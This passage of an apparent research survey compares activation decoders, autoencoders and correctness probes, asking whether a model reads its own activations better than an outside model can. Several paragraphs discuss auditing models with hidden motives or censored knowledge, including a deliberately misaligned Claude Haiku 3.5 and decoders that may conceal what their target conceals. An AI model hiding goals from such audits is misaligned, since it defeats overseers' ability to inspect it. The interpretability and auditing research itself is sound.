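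| Kind of question | At least 3 for topic | At least 3 for detail |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 64–70% | 24–30% |
| Comprehension | 40–54% | 24–26% |
| Gist | 8–16% | 4–6% |

In one case, the text reported that Syria had pulled its security forces out of several places in Lebanon. The decoder got the theme and the country right but little else, answering that Lebanese security forces were moving into a refugee camp to keep out Palestinian refugees.

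Both decoders get most details wrong, so we can't infer from the narrow gap between them how they would compare if both read activations well. With a better method, the outsider might catch up completely, or the copy might recover details that the outsider can't.

### Why the feature experiment found a larger gap

Qwen3-8B was much further behind in Li and colleagues' experiment, and several differences could explain why.

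One is the adapter. Each of their matrices gave the decoder a single converted vector, whereas UAV's adapter gives it 64 soft tokens and can make nonlinear corrections. But size alone doesn't seem to help. Among simpler adapters without attention, one with 100 million parameters reached a validation loss of 1.683, while one with over a billion did worse, at 1.741. Even the smallest of these was nonlinear and about six times larger than one of Li and colleagues' matrices, so the comparison doesn't show how well a single matrix would have done.

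The alignment stage probably matters more. Qwen3-8B had to learn its matrices from feature labels alone, but UAV's adapter first learns from ordinary text. Skipping this stage lowered every score. The drop was larger with 951,000 question-and-answer pairs than with 500,000, so more labelled data did not make up for the missing alignment. The second stage also uses more data, with at least seven times as many examples for one layer as the feature experiment had labels per layer.

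The kind of question also differs. If a model reads "Bacqueville is a commune in the Eure department in Normandy in northern France" and the question is which country Bacqueville is in, the answer is France whichever model read the text, and any competent model is likely to represent it. But the correct description of a feature depends on what makes a particular direction active inside the target, so the outsider can't rely on the target having represented the text the way the outsider would.

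UAV's questions can't be used to test whether a model has special knowledge of itself, because anyone with the text could answer them. The first training stage deliberately introduces the text-inversion confound by training the system to reconstruct the text. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* presents its answers as a readout of recoverable information and disclaims any causal or mechanistic explanation.

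Finally, UAV's test questions come from the same 15 sources as its training questions and use the same kind of vector. The closest test in the feature experiment used held-out features, and there Qwen3-8B scored about nine tenths as high as the copy. On UAV's fact questions, Qwen3-4B also reached nine tenths of the copy's ROUGE-L score. The agreement may be partly luck because the scales differ, but the two experiments look much more consistent when compared this way. The gaps of 20 to 30 points appeared only on kinds of vector absent from training, which UAV doesn't test.

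To test directly which differences matter, one could train Qwen on Li and colleagues' feature labels through UAV's adapter, with and without the alignment stage.

### Autoencoders that start from the target

Another family of decoders from 2026 mostly keeps to copies. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. One, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a description z. The other, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training minimises the average of

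‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstruction. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer the reconstruction gets. This needs no answer key, so researchers can look for things they hadn't thought to ask about.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started with two copies of the target model, a verbalizer that describes activations and a second model that reconstructs the activations from those descriptions. An untrained copy's descriptions were nonsense, so they first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. The reconstructions then explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised this to 60–80%. In informal experiments, adding a learned linear map before the verbalizer helped a little more.

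The evidence on mismatched pairs covers only closely related models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw good transfer between fine-tuned versions of a target but didn't study it carefully. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this more directly by applying autoencoders trained for one model to lightly fine-tuned descendants, and found little loss in explained variance. Like the results for activation oracles, these results support reusing a parent model's decoder, but they don't show how well a verbalizer from another model family would do. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), one of the most recent studies, again uses a single model, Qwen3-8B, for both the activations and the verbalizer.

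### The case for an outside decoder

The clearest reason to want an outside decoder is to save compute, because a copy is always as large as its target. Training a 12-billion-parameter model to decode itself with UAV took 7.1 GPU-hours per pass over the data in the first stage and 26.5 in the second. Using Qwen3-4B as the decoder reduced these to 2.7 and 11.6. The validation loss rose from 1.600 to 1.659, but the two decoders probably split text into tokens differently, so their losses per token aren't strictly comparable.

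The saving is a factor of 2.3 to 2.6, close to the threefold difference in size, so most of it probably comes from training a smaller decoder. The researchers attribute it to recording the activations in advance, so that the target doesn't have to stay in memory, but a self-decoder could use recorded activations too.

Saving compute matters more for natural language autoencoders. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the reinforcement learning alone took 1.5 days on 16 H100 chips, or 576 GPU-hours. The verbalizer also writes about 500 tokens per activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. A verbalizer built from a smaller, different model would take less compute to train and run, but it would lose an unknown amount of quality.

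An outside decoder can also work when it is much smaller than its target. Qwen3-4B read four models from other families and scored highest on Yi-1.5, which has more than eight times as many parameters. An auditor who examines many models would save more by reusing the trained decoder, but adapter-only transfer gave mixed results. With a LoRA learned on Llama, Qwen3-4B read its own activations slightly better than after full training (0.260 against 0.254 on ROUGE-L), though the full run used the older settings. With a LoRA learned on Qwen, its score on Llama fell from 0.274 to 0.257, a larger drop than the gap between the copy and the fully trained outsider. Each new target and each layer also needs its own adapter.

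Adapters may work less well between models with different designs. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) trained small networks to map one model's activations to another's, then tested whether the mapped activation could be matched to the correct one among 20 candidates. Mapping from the small Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B, which all read text from left to right, succeeded 45% and 50% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. For FLAN-T5, whose encoder reads in both directions, the success rate was 5%, the same as chance. The test used only 20 questions, so these results are tentative.

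An auditor might also trust an outside decoder more, because a copy of a target that has learned to conceal something starts from the same weights and may conceal it too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that a verbalizer may still report honestly, because its training rewards complete descriptions of the activation. In one of their audits, a verbalizer that started from a deliberately misaligned version of Claude Haiku 3.5 revealed the model's hidden motive, and sometimes named the fictitious Oxford study that had taught the model about that motive. An outside decoder might never have produced that name, but the copy already had the study in its weights, which makes it harder to tell how much it read from the activation.

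## Does a decoder do better on itself because it knows the same facts?

Shared knowledge can give a copy of the target a large advantage on questions about facts, but it probably explains little of the copy's lead in describing features. A decoder can answer a factual question from its own training instead of from the activation. Suppose the target processes a sentence about someone called Alice, and the decoder is asked which country she comes from but recovers only her name from the activation. If both models learned in training that Alice is French, the decoder can still give an answer that matches the target's knowledge. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes such explanations as drawing on the decoder's own forward pass instead of the target's.

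A copy starts with everything the target knows, mistakes included, while an outside model shares only part of it.

### When shared knowledge favours the copy

Whether this creates a self-advantage depends on what counts as a correct answer. Suppose every decoder recovers the name on the same share r of questions and always fills in the rest from memory.

If the answer key contains true facts, decoder A scores r·k_A on any target, where k_A is the share of the facts that A knows. The crossed formula then gives

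[r·k_A + r·k_B − r·k_A − r·k_B] / 2 = 0

A may beat B by r(k_A − k_B) on one target, but only because A knows more, and it would beat B by the same amount on any other target.

If the answer key contains the target's own answers, right or wrong, a copy of the target scores r. An outsider scores r·m, where m is the share of questions that the two models answer the same way. The self-advantage is r(1 − m). With r = 0.8 and m = 0.6, that is 32 points, even though both decoders have read only names. Restricting a test to facts the target can recall has a similar effect, because the copy can recall all of them and the outsider only some.

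### Benchmarks that a model can solve without activations

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Millicent Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) examines six sets of factual questions that earlier work used to evaluate decoders. (This is a different team from the Li and colleagues who ran the feature experiment.) In each set, the target reads a short text and the decoder names something related to the text's subject. For example, the target might read "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin" and the decoder would have to name the country's official currency. Other questions are about athletes' sports and positions, the companies behind products, the countries foods come from, and the constellations stars belong to.

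They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, an open model from the French company Mistral, each decode its own activations in two ways: with Patchscopes, which needs no training, and with a decoder trained on LatentQA. As a baseline, they gave the same model the text and the question, with no activations. The average accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Model | Patchscopes | LatentQA decoder | Text only |
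|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 38 | 64 | 64 |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 27 | 61 | 68 |

The LatentQA decoder beat the baseline in a few categories. For Llama, for example, it scored 84% on athletes' sports, against the baseline's 76%. But an answer counted only if it appeared in the first 20 tokens, which penalises an ordinary chat model for being wordy.

The baseline is given the text and the decoder is not, so Millicent Li and colleagues also had to show that a decoder could recover the text. They trained another copy of Llama to reconstruct texts from the texts' layer-15 activations. With the activations at every token, the reconstructions were nearly word-perfect. With only one activation, the best model kept the structure but lost details, changing "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" to "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". An ordinary Llama that answered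 from the full reconstructions also averaged 64%.

These results show that a good score on these questions is no evidence that a decoder has read information stored in the target, though they don't prove that decoders reconstruct the text and then answer using facts learned in training.

Self-decoding can still score far higher than cross-decoding on the same questions. When Ministral was trained on LatentQA to read Llama's activations, it averaged 8%, compared with 61% for the copy of Llama at the same layer. Given activations from a text about paella and the Balearic Islands, it named Japan as the dish's country of origin. Ministral can answer 68% of these questions when it has the text, so it must have failed to read the vectors rather than lacked the knowledge. Millicent Li and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have been inadequate. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* got much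 better results with a trained adapter, which suggests that the training was inadequate.

### Censored facts in Qwen

The confound also affects audits. The blog post *current activation oracles are hard to use* describes an attempt to extract facts that Qwen3 censors, using the oracles that Karvonen and colleagues released. The target wrote about the persecution of Falun Gong, the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or the detention of Uyghurs, and the oracle had to report whether the target was withholding anything.

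The oracle often gave good answers, but it had started as a copy of Qwen3 and had learned the same facts. An ordinary copy of Qwen that read only the transcript did about as well and gave more detail on two of the three topics. The oracle sometimes revealed more without activations than with them, apparently because its training had weakened the censorship. Three prompts are a small sample, but a correct answer here is clearly weak evidence of what was in the activations. The paper version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends also running every such test without activations as a standard check.

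### Teaching the target facts that the decoder lacks

Millicent Li and colleagues built PersonaQA, a set of 72 invented people, to separate the two sources of knowledge. Each person has a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They trained the target on 500 biographies and interviews per person, but did not show them to the decoder.

In the stereotyped version, Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the shuffled version, he comes from France and likes skiing. In the fantasy version, Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and likes zephyrball. The target read only "My name is" followed by the name. The decoder then had to complete phrases such as "The country of origin for", with the target's activations in place of the name.

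The LatentQA decoder's accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Facts the target had learned | Answers counted as correct | Country | Food | Drink | Music | Sport | Board game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped | stereotyped | 72 | 19 | 1 | 33 | 29 | 42 |
| Shuffled | shuffled | 3 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Shuffled | stereotyped | 94 | 17 | 3 | 49 | 36 | 42 |
| Fantasy | fantasy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

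With the shuffled target, the decoder named the country that fits the person's name 94% of the time and the country the target had learned 3% of the time. It had evidently recovered the name and guessed the country from it. Testing only the stereotyped version would have wrongly suggested that the decoder was reading the target's knowledge.

Patchscopes produces one answer for each layer of the decoder and is counted as correct if any of them is right. Scored this way, it seemed to do better on the shuffled facts, with 24% for sports and 27% for board games. When the researchers gave an ordinary Llama the same questions and the same number of tries, but no activations, it scored 19% on both.

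It is less clear that the decoder was at fault for missing the target's facts. When prompted, the target could recall 50% to 92% of the fantasy facts, depending on the attribute. But processing "My name is Gravos Brixuna" does not require recalling his country, so the activations may have held little about it. In a related data set with at most ten possible answers per attribute, a linear probe trained on the activations averaged only 25% accuracy on people not in its training data. The decoder would also have had to produce words it had never seen, such as "Veloria".

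Millicent Li and colleagues next trained the decoder on 160 people from a larger fantasy world and tested it on 40 others whom only the target had been trained on. Its average accuracy rose from zero to 24%. The same decoder averaged 27% on activations from an ordinary Llama that had not been trained on the fantasy world, so the target's training made no visible difference. The comparison is loose, because the decoder may have been trained on some of the people in the second test. The rise could mean that a decoder needs the right vocabulary before it can report what the activations encode, but with so few possible answers, a decoder can also get many right by guessing.

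### How large could the effect be?

Millicent Li and colleagues provide rough evidence on this question in an appendix. They gave a person's name to a target model that had learned the shuffled facts, then used Patchscopes to decode its activations with two models, the ordinary instruction-tuned Llama and one that had also learned the shuffled facts.

Across the first ten layers, the ordinary Llama answered correctly 2–3% of the time, the same as on a target that had never learned the facts. The decoder that had learned the same facts as the target answered correctly 19–35% of the time. The two decoders are closely related models, so a difference in activation format is unlikely to explain a gap of 16 to 32 points. On questions like these, having learned the same facts can make a copy of the target look like a far better decoder than even a closely related model.

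The table doesn't include a result for the informed decoder reading an uninformed target. If that combination also scored about 30%, all the knowledge would have come from the decoder. If it scored near zero, the decoder would have needed something from the target as well.

One other experiment showed knowledge passing from target to decoder. The target read a description of a person's country and tastes that ended with "Their name is", and the decoder had to supply the name. A decoder that had learned different facts about the same people got part of the name right up to 14% of the time when reading the target's last layers, but never the full name. The same decoder scored zero when reading a target that had learned the same facts it had, so the correct parts must have come from the better-informed target's activations.

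Millicent Li and colleagues offer a mundane explanation for the advantage, which is real for close relatives but comes from matching representations. They took the activation from one layer of the target and inserted it at the same layer of a closely related model, which finished the target's computation and wrote the first name that the target was about to write. An unrelated model could not do this unless the activation was translated first.

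### Which self-advantages are exposed?

Shared factual knowledge is most likely to affect results on the intervention tasks, because they grade the decoder against the target's own output. A copy of the target tends to make the same factual mistakes, and it is hard to separate this from an ability to simulate the target's answer.

The correct answers to the fact questions in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* come from the source texts, not from the target model, so a copy of the target gains nothing from sharing its mistakes. But a decoder that recovers only a person's name can still supply the profession from memory. The copy of Llama is larger than Qwen3-4B and probably stores more facts about people and places, which could explain its lead on these questions.

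Shared knowledge is much less likely to help a decoder with feature descriptions. The decoder receives a direction that doesn't come from any particular text, and a third model wrote the label after reading texts on which the feature is active. If a decoder can tell that a direction is active on "Paris", "Tokyo" and "NYC", it needs only common knowledge to call it "city names". There will be exceptions, such as a feature for the players of one minor football club. But a better map removed most of Llama-3.1-70B's shortfall on held-out features without changing the model's knowledge of the world.

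Activation differences are somewhere in between. If two sentences differ only in whether they name Paris or Rome, a decoder might read the cities and add the countries from memory. But the score in the feature experiment depended on predicting where the resulting direction is active, and extra facts about France help little with that.

### Replies from people who build decoders

Karvonen and colleagues made their own version of PersonaQA in response to this criticism and tested their oracles on its invented people. They question how high an oracle could score on it, because their target models usually gave the facts when asked open-ended questions but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions. The knowledge may therefore be too brittle to appear reliably in the activations.

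The oracles' gain over an untrained decoder, from 5% to 14%, is encouraging, but part of it could come from better guessing. Training may have taught the oracles to answer with common foods and sports in the right format, which an untrained decoder often fails to do. Running the oracles on the original model, which never learned the facts, would show how often they guess correctly.

The secret-word models provide stronger evidence. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) took decoders trained on four base models and applied them, unchanged, to versions of those models that had learned to hint at different words. For each base model, three versions processed the same chat template and user message, and the decoder gave a different answer for each. Neither text inversion nor the decoder's own knowledge can explain the differences, because the text and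 the decoder were the same each time.

Even here, a raw success rate can mislead. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* counted how often descriptions of each model mentioned the other models' secret words. These false positives were rare for most words, but with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 40% of the descriptions of models with other secrets mentioned "book". A decoder that produces "book" this often will do well on the model whose secret is "book", even if it gets no information from the activations.

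Decoders do worse when the target's knowledge differs only because of its prompt. In a test from *current activation oracles are hard to use*, Qwen3-32B worked on puzzles that were either complete or missing essential information. The oracle read activations from neutral phrases that occurred with both kinds of puzzle, such as "That means we only need to". It gave the same verdict on both in 53 of 54 cases and never identified what was missing. Fine-tuning that affects every answer may leave a stronger trace than a gap in one puzzle.

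Other researchers have changed the decoders. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that training on questions that text inversion can't solve modestly reduces vagueness and hallucination. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), the decoder writes out what it recovers before seeing any question, and another model answers from that text. An auditor can check whether Alice's country was in the text or came from the model that answered. But the decoder could still add the country itself.

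### A comparison without the confound

Millicent Li and colleagues suggest testing decoders on inputs that the target and the decoder would answer differently. If the target's activations change the decoder's answer, this may indicate that the decoder is reading the target. Li and colleagues also suggest using facts from after the decoder's training data ends.

To measure self-advantage, a researcher could make two versions of model A. One, A₁, learns that Alice comes from France, and the other, A₂, learns that she comes from Peru. Both read the same sentence about her. A decoder D that has learned neither fact then gets the score

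R(D, A) = ½ [P(France | A₁) − P(France | A₂) + P(Peru | A₂) − P(Peru | A₁)]

where P(France | A₁) is how often D answers "France" when it reads A₁. A decoder that answers from memory gives the same answers for both versions and scores 0, however lucky its guesses. A perfect reader scores 1.

The researcher would compute R for a copy of the original A and for an outside model B with a well-trained adapter, then do the same with two versions of B and apply the crossed formula to the four values. Neither decoder knows the invented facts, so knowledge of them can't favour either one. The copy could still do better because it needs no translation, so a positive result would not establish self-knowledge.

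No published study seems to have made this comparison. The decoders in the PersonaQA and secret-word experiments lack the target's new facts, but they start from the same model as the target or a close relative. The secret-word models would be a convenient place to start, because they already exist for several base models and their secrets are single words that any decoder knows.

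## Do a model's activations reveal more about its own correctness than another model's activations do?

On ordinary sets of questions, a model's activations mostly reveal no more about its own correctness than another model's do. For example, a classifier that reads Llama's activations predicts which questions Llama will get right about as well as one that reads another model's activations. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's own activations were slightly better predictors on factual questions that only one of two models answers correctly, but not in mathematics. This advantage suggests that activations hold some model-specific information, though the choice of questions probably exaggerates the advantage.

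### Replacing the decoder with a probe

In the decoding experiments, a language model turned activations into words, so a copy's lead could come from its format, its knowledge or its skill at writing descriptions. A probe brings none of these. It is a simple classifier, usually

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is an activation, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and p is the estimated probability that the target will answer correctly. Training sets w and b using questions that the target has already answered.

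The researcher gives the target and another model the same questions, then trains one probe on each model's activations to predict whether the *target* answers correctly. Each probe is trained directly on the activations it reads, so neither has to translate between models. If the probe on the target's own activations (the self-probe) predicts better, those activations must contain information about the target's success that the other model's activations lack or contain only in a form that a simple probe can't use.

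Unlike a cross-decoder, the outside probe doesn't receive the target's activations. If the self-probe predicted the target's correctness better than the outside probe, that would show that the target's activations contain model-specific information about its correctness. It wouldn't show that a copy of the target is best at decoding that information, because a different model given the same activations might decode it just as well.

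The usual score is the AUC (also called AUROC), which is the probability that a question the target gets right receives a higher p than a question it gets wrong. AUCs here are multiplied by 100, so guessing scores 50 and a perfect ranking scores 100.

How much better a model's own activations predict its correctness depends on which other model they are compared with. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) used a text-embedding model with only 22.7 million parameters, which can identify a question's topic but holds little factual knowledge. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, a classifier reading this model's output predicted Llama-3-8B's correctness with an AUC of 83, compared with 89 for one reading Llama's activations. Much of both scores came from identifying the topic, since Llama did well in some domains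 and badly in others. When the training and test questions came from different domains, the scores fell to 58 and 70. Seo and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to self-awareness, but another model with more factual knowledge might close it, so one similar in size to Llama would be a fairer comparison.

### Two large models predict each other

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026; first released September 2025) compared large models directly, but they fine-tuned language models instead of using probes. They collected Qwen2.5-72B's and Llama-3-70B's written answers to MMLU questions, and a judge model graded them against the answer key. They trained each model with LoRA on about 10,000 examples to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a named target's answer is correct. They used the probability of "yes" as the confidence score.

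In one condition, the predictor saw the question and the target's answer. In the other, it saw only the question and had to predict whether the target would answer correctly. A model predicting its own correctness processes the question with nearly its original weights, so it can use any information in its activations about how likely it is to succeed.

| Target | Predictor | Question only: accuracy | Question only: AUC | With answer: accuracy | With answer: AUC |
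|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 83.1 | 76.3 | 84.6 | 83.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3-70B | 82.8 | 73.2 | 84.4 | 78.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | Llama-3-70B | 77.6 | 74.7 | 80.7 | 78.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 78.2 | 75.3 | 84.4 | 87.5 |

When the answer is visible, Qwen predicts Llama's correctness much better than Llama does. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge. A predictor that knows the right answer can check the target's answer against it, and Qwen scores 83.5% on MMLU, compared with 78.3% for Llama.

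Other studies confirm that a model can detect errors in another model's answer once it reads that answer. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, trained classifiers to find the word at which a false or unsupported claim begins. Activations from another model reading the finished text worked as well as or better than those of the model that wrote it, even when the other model was smaller. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) gave an observer model the source passages, the question and the answer. A single probe on the observer's activations detected unsupported answers from six different models with an AUC of 88 to 89, depending on the observer. Detecting a bad answer appears to require little access to the model that wrote it, so a test of self-knowledge has to use activations from before the answer is written.

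In the question-only condition, the accuracies differ by at most 0.6 points, but they aren't very informative. A predictor that always said "yes" would be right about as often, because the targets answer most questions correctly. By AUC, Qwen leads Llama by 3.1 points on Qwen's results and by 0.6 on Llama's. The crossed formula gives a self-advantage of

(76.3 + 74.7 − 73.2 − 75.3) / 2 = 1.25 points

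The same calculation gives 0.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B paired with Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.5 for Qwen2.5-7B paired with Qwen3-8B. All three values are positive, but with about 3,500 test questions, each AUC has a standard error of roughly 1 point. The results rule out a large self-advantage on MMLU, but not a small one.

Fine-tuning might have hidden some self-knowledge, so Xiao and colleagues also had five smaller models predict their own and one another's correctness without training. The AUC averaged 68.5 when models predicted their own correctness and 69.4 when they predicted that of others. As in the crossed formula, differences in skill and difficulty cancel out here. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of all five models, and it scored lowest when predicting itself.

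### Agreement between models hides differences

Ashuach and colleagues ran the probe comparison on three instruction-tuned target models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They tested factual knowledge with Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, omitting HotpotQA's supporting documents so that the models had to answer from memory. They tested mathematics with competition problems from MATH and school word problems from GSM1K. Each dataset had about 10,000 questions, except Mintaka with 4,000 and GSM1K with 1,000.

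The researchers gave each model the question and recorded its activation at the last token before its answer. They did this at every fifth layer, trained a separate probe for each of those layers, and averaged the probes' AUCs. The outside activations came from the other two models and from Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a model of similar size that turns text into vectors instead of answering questions.

On the full test sets, the self-probes had a small lead over the embedding model on factual questions and none in mathematics. The best peer model matched the self-probe everywhere except for Gemma on factual questions. That exception is ambiguous because Gemma's activations were also the best outside source in seven of the nine factual comparisons, so they may represent questions better whichever model's correctness is being predicted.

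Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was hiding a difference between what a model's own activations reveal about its correctness and what another model's do. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. If Gemma's activations showed perfectly whether Gemma would succeed, and nothing else, a probe reading them would still correctly predict Llama's result on about 80% of the factual questions, so Gemma's private information about itself would be mistaken for public information about Llama.

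They therefore trained the probes on all questions but tested them only on those where one model was right and the other wrong. On these questions, the self-probe beat the best outside probe by a statistically significant margin in all nine factual settings. The result held when small neural networks replaced the linear probes.

They describe the lead as about 5%, which is easy to misread. It is the share of the distance to a perfect score that the self-probe closes:

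100 × (AUC_self − AUC_peer) / (100 − AUC_peer)

If the peer scores 50, a 5% lead means that the self-probe scores 52.5. An appendix gives the leads in AUC points after the addition of a much larger model, Qwen-3-32B, as both a target and a possible outsider:

| Target | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | −1.1 |
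| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.4 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.0 | 2.2 | 1.5 | −0.9 |

For the original three targets, seven of the nine factual leads remain significant, the exceptions being Gemma and Qwen-2.5-7B, both on Mintaka. The self-probes' scores on these factual questions, calculated from the published percentages, are about 50 to 57, and the best peers' are about 48 to 56, so neither is much better than guessing. Using the best layer instead of the average raises the leads to between 3 and 8 points.

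A model's own activations have no advantage in the early layers. The advantage becomes reliably positive starting somewhere around layers 10 to 15, a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network, and then grows. Ashuach and colleagues interpret this as the model gradually retrieving a fact from memory. Early layers mostly represent the wording, which is the same for every model, whereas later layers may reflect whether this model has found an answer.

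Much of the signal seems to be the target model's familiarity with the things a question mentions. When the target received only a question's names and nouns, probes kept 54 to 75% of their above-chance performance on the factual datasets. A model's familiarity with an obscure footballer depends on its training data, so this result is consistent with a model-specific signal, but most models will be unfamiliar with the same footballers.

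### Does testing on disagreements exaggerate the lead?

It probably does. When exactly one of models A and B is right, every success for A is a failure for B. For any score s computed on these questions,

AUC_A(s) = 100 − AUC_B(s)

where AUC_A measures how well s predicts A's success and AUC_B how well it predicts B's. A score that predicts B's success at 55 must predict A's at 45.

This matters because A and B agree on four fifths of the factual questions used in training, so a probe on B's activations learns to treat signs that B is correct as evidence that A is correct too. On the disagreement questions, B being correct always means that A is wrong. In the example with Gemma, the probe that was right about Llama 80% of the time would be wrong on every disagreement question. A self-probe with no useful information about these questions would do better by guessing.

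Real activations are far less revealing than those in that example. The best peer probes score close to 50 on these questions, so the push towards the wrong answer can't have been very strong unless other information offset it. But the leads are only 2 or 3 points, so even a weak push could explain much of them.

Ashuach and colleagues knew about the inversion, so they didn't train on the disagreement questions alone, where a probe could have used the peer's success as a reversed label. In an appendix, they also respond to the objection that disagreement questions are just harder and less typical. They argue that this would make both probes worse by a similar amount, but the peer probes got much worse while the self-probes kept a lead. This reasonably answers the objection about difficulty, but it doesn't address the inverted signal, which would also hurt the peer probes more. The pattern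 across layers doesn't separate the two explanations either, since the peer's signs of its own success should also build up in its later layers.

Even a lead produced entirely by this inversion would be evidence that some models' activations contain model-specific information, because signs of B's success can mislead the probe about A only if B's activations hold information specific to B. It wouldn't show that the target's activations contain such information, or how much.

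A third model would make a better outsider. If Gemma is equally similar to Llama and Qwen, it will agree with each about equally often on questions where the two disagree, so signs of its own success shouldn't be systematically misleading. The embedding model might be even better because it gives no answers.

Another option is to test on all questions but give one probe both models' activations. If adding Llama's activations to Gemma's helps the probe predict whether Llama answers correctly, Llama's contain something the probe couldn't get from Gemma's. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) used this design with a different baseline. It first combined the information available from a model's output, then added the model's hidden states, which raised the AUC by only 0.4 points for open-ended answers and 3.9 for multiple choice.

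Even if a self-probe does better, it may not be detecting correctness itself. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) examined cases where a model's verdict on its own answer was wrong. Probes trained on correctness often matched the verdict, ranking wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. The verdict would still be information about the model, but an auditor who treated it as a measure of correctness would trust some wrong answers that the model endorsed.

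### What the missing gap in mathematics shows

Ashuach and colleagues conclude that whether a model solves a math problem depends on the problem's structure, which any competent model can detect. Their best evidence is that other models' activations predicted the target model's correctness at least as well as its own activations did at nearly every layer, and usually better on GSM1K.

In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) later found a similar result on olympiad problems. They trained probes on the activations of four models to predict how long one of them, Qwen3.5-4B, would reason about a problem. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.79 with the actual lengths, whichever model's activations the probe used. Reasoning length isn't correctness, but Qwen's own activations gave no visible advantage in predicting this aspect of its behaviour.

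*HARISSA* (2026) reports a similar contrast between reasoning and facts. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, a small classifier that read only the question's text predicted a model's correctness with an AUC of 74, compared with 81 for a probe on the model's own activations before it answered. On medical exam questions, the figures were 53 and 63. The text alone therefore gave most of the available signal for reasoning but little for medical facts. A peer model with medical knowledge might have done better than the small text classifier.

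The mathematical result suggests a narrower conclusion because the probe reads activations at the end of the question. By then, a model may already be retrieving a fact, but it hasn't yet solved a mathematical problem. In the mathematical tests, the target models went on to write up to 2,048 tokens of working, and could make a mistake anywhere in it. The absence of a gap therefore shows at most that a model has no special information about its chances *before it starts*. Probes on the question are also generally less reliable in mathematics. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) found that probes that predicted correctness elsewhere generalised poorly to mathematical reasoning.

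In the disagreement test for Llama on MATH, the published figures imply that the self-probe and the best outsider both scored just under 40, well below guessing. This is probably because the problems that only Llama solves are ones a stronger model got wrong, so they tend to look hard. A probe that has learned to expect failure on hard problems gives them low scores even though Llama solved them. When both probes fail in this way, a tie between them is weak evidence about whether private information exists. The tie for Gemma is more informative, because both probes scored about 66.

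Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* that activations recorded before a model answers encode a "model-specific" difficulty, which differs from how hard human students find the same problems. They didn't test whether another language model's activations encode the same difficulty, so their finding doesn't contradict the idea that mathematical difficulty is public.

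Private information could still appear while the model is working. Bulut (2026) explains in *It's the Problem, Not the Path* that detecting it requires comparing several attempts at the *same* problem, because with one attempt per problem, a probe can score well just by recognising which problems are hard. Bulut reconstructed an earlier probe that predicted success from the first four tokens of a model's reasoning. It scored 85 across problems but 50, no better than guessing, when ranking attempts at the same problem.

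In a separate test on MATH, signals from the first 512 tokens did not detectably improve predictions made from the problem alone. That test had only 17 problems, and its uncertainty range includes a useful improvement. Bulut didn't compare a model's activations with those of a peer model given the same attempts, so we don't know whether any signal that emerges later in the reasoning would appear only in that model's own activations.

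## Does the same advantage appear when models predict or explain their behaviour?

After training, a model can predict its own short answers much better than another model can predict them. The advantage mostly disappears for long responses and general tendencies, and when both models can see the target's answer. None of these tests uses activations, but the activation studies took their main comparison from them. The tests also suggest that a copy of the target will have an advantage when it can work out the answer by doing the task itself.

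### Two models trained on the same record

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked whether a language model can learn things about itself that its training data don't contain. They count a model M1's knowledge of a fact as introspective if M1 reports the fact correctly and a stronger model M2 does not, even when M2 has M1's training data and receives the same question. In practice, they gave M2 many examples of M1's behaviour, which they considered roughly equivalent to M1's training data for this purpose.

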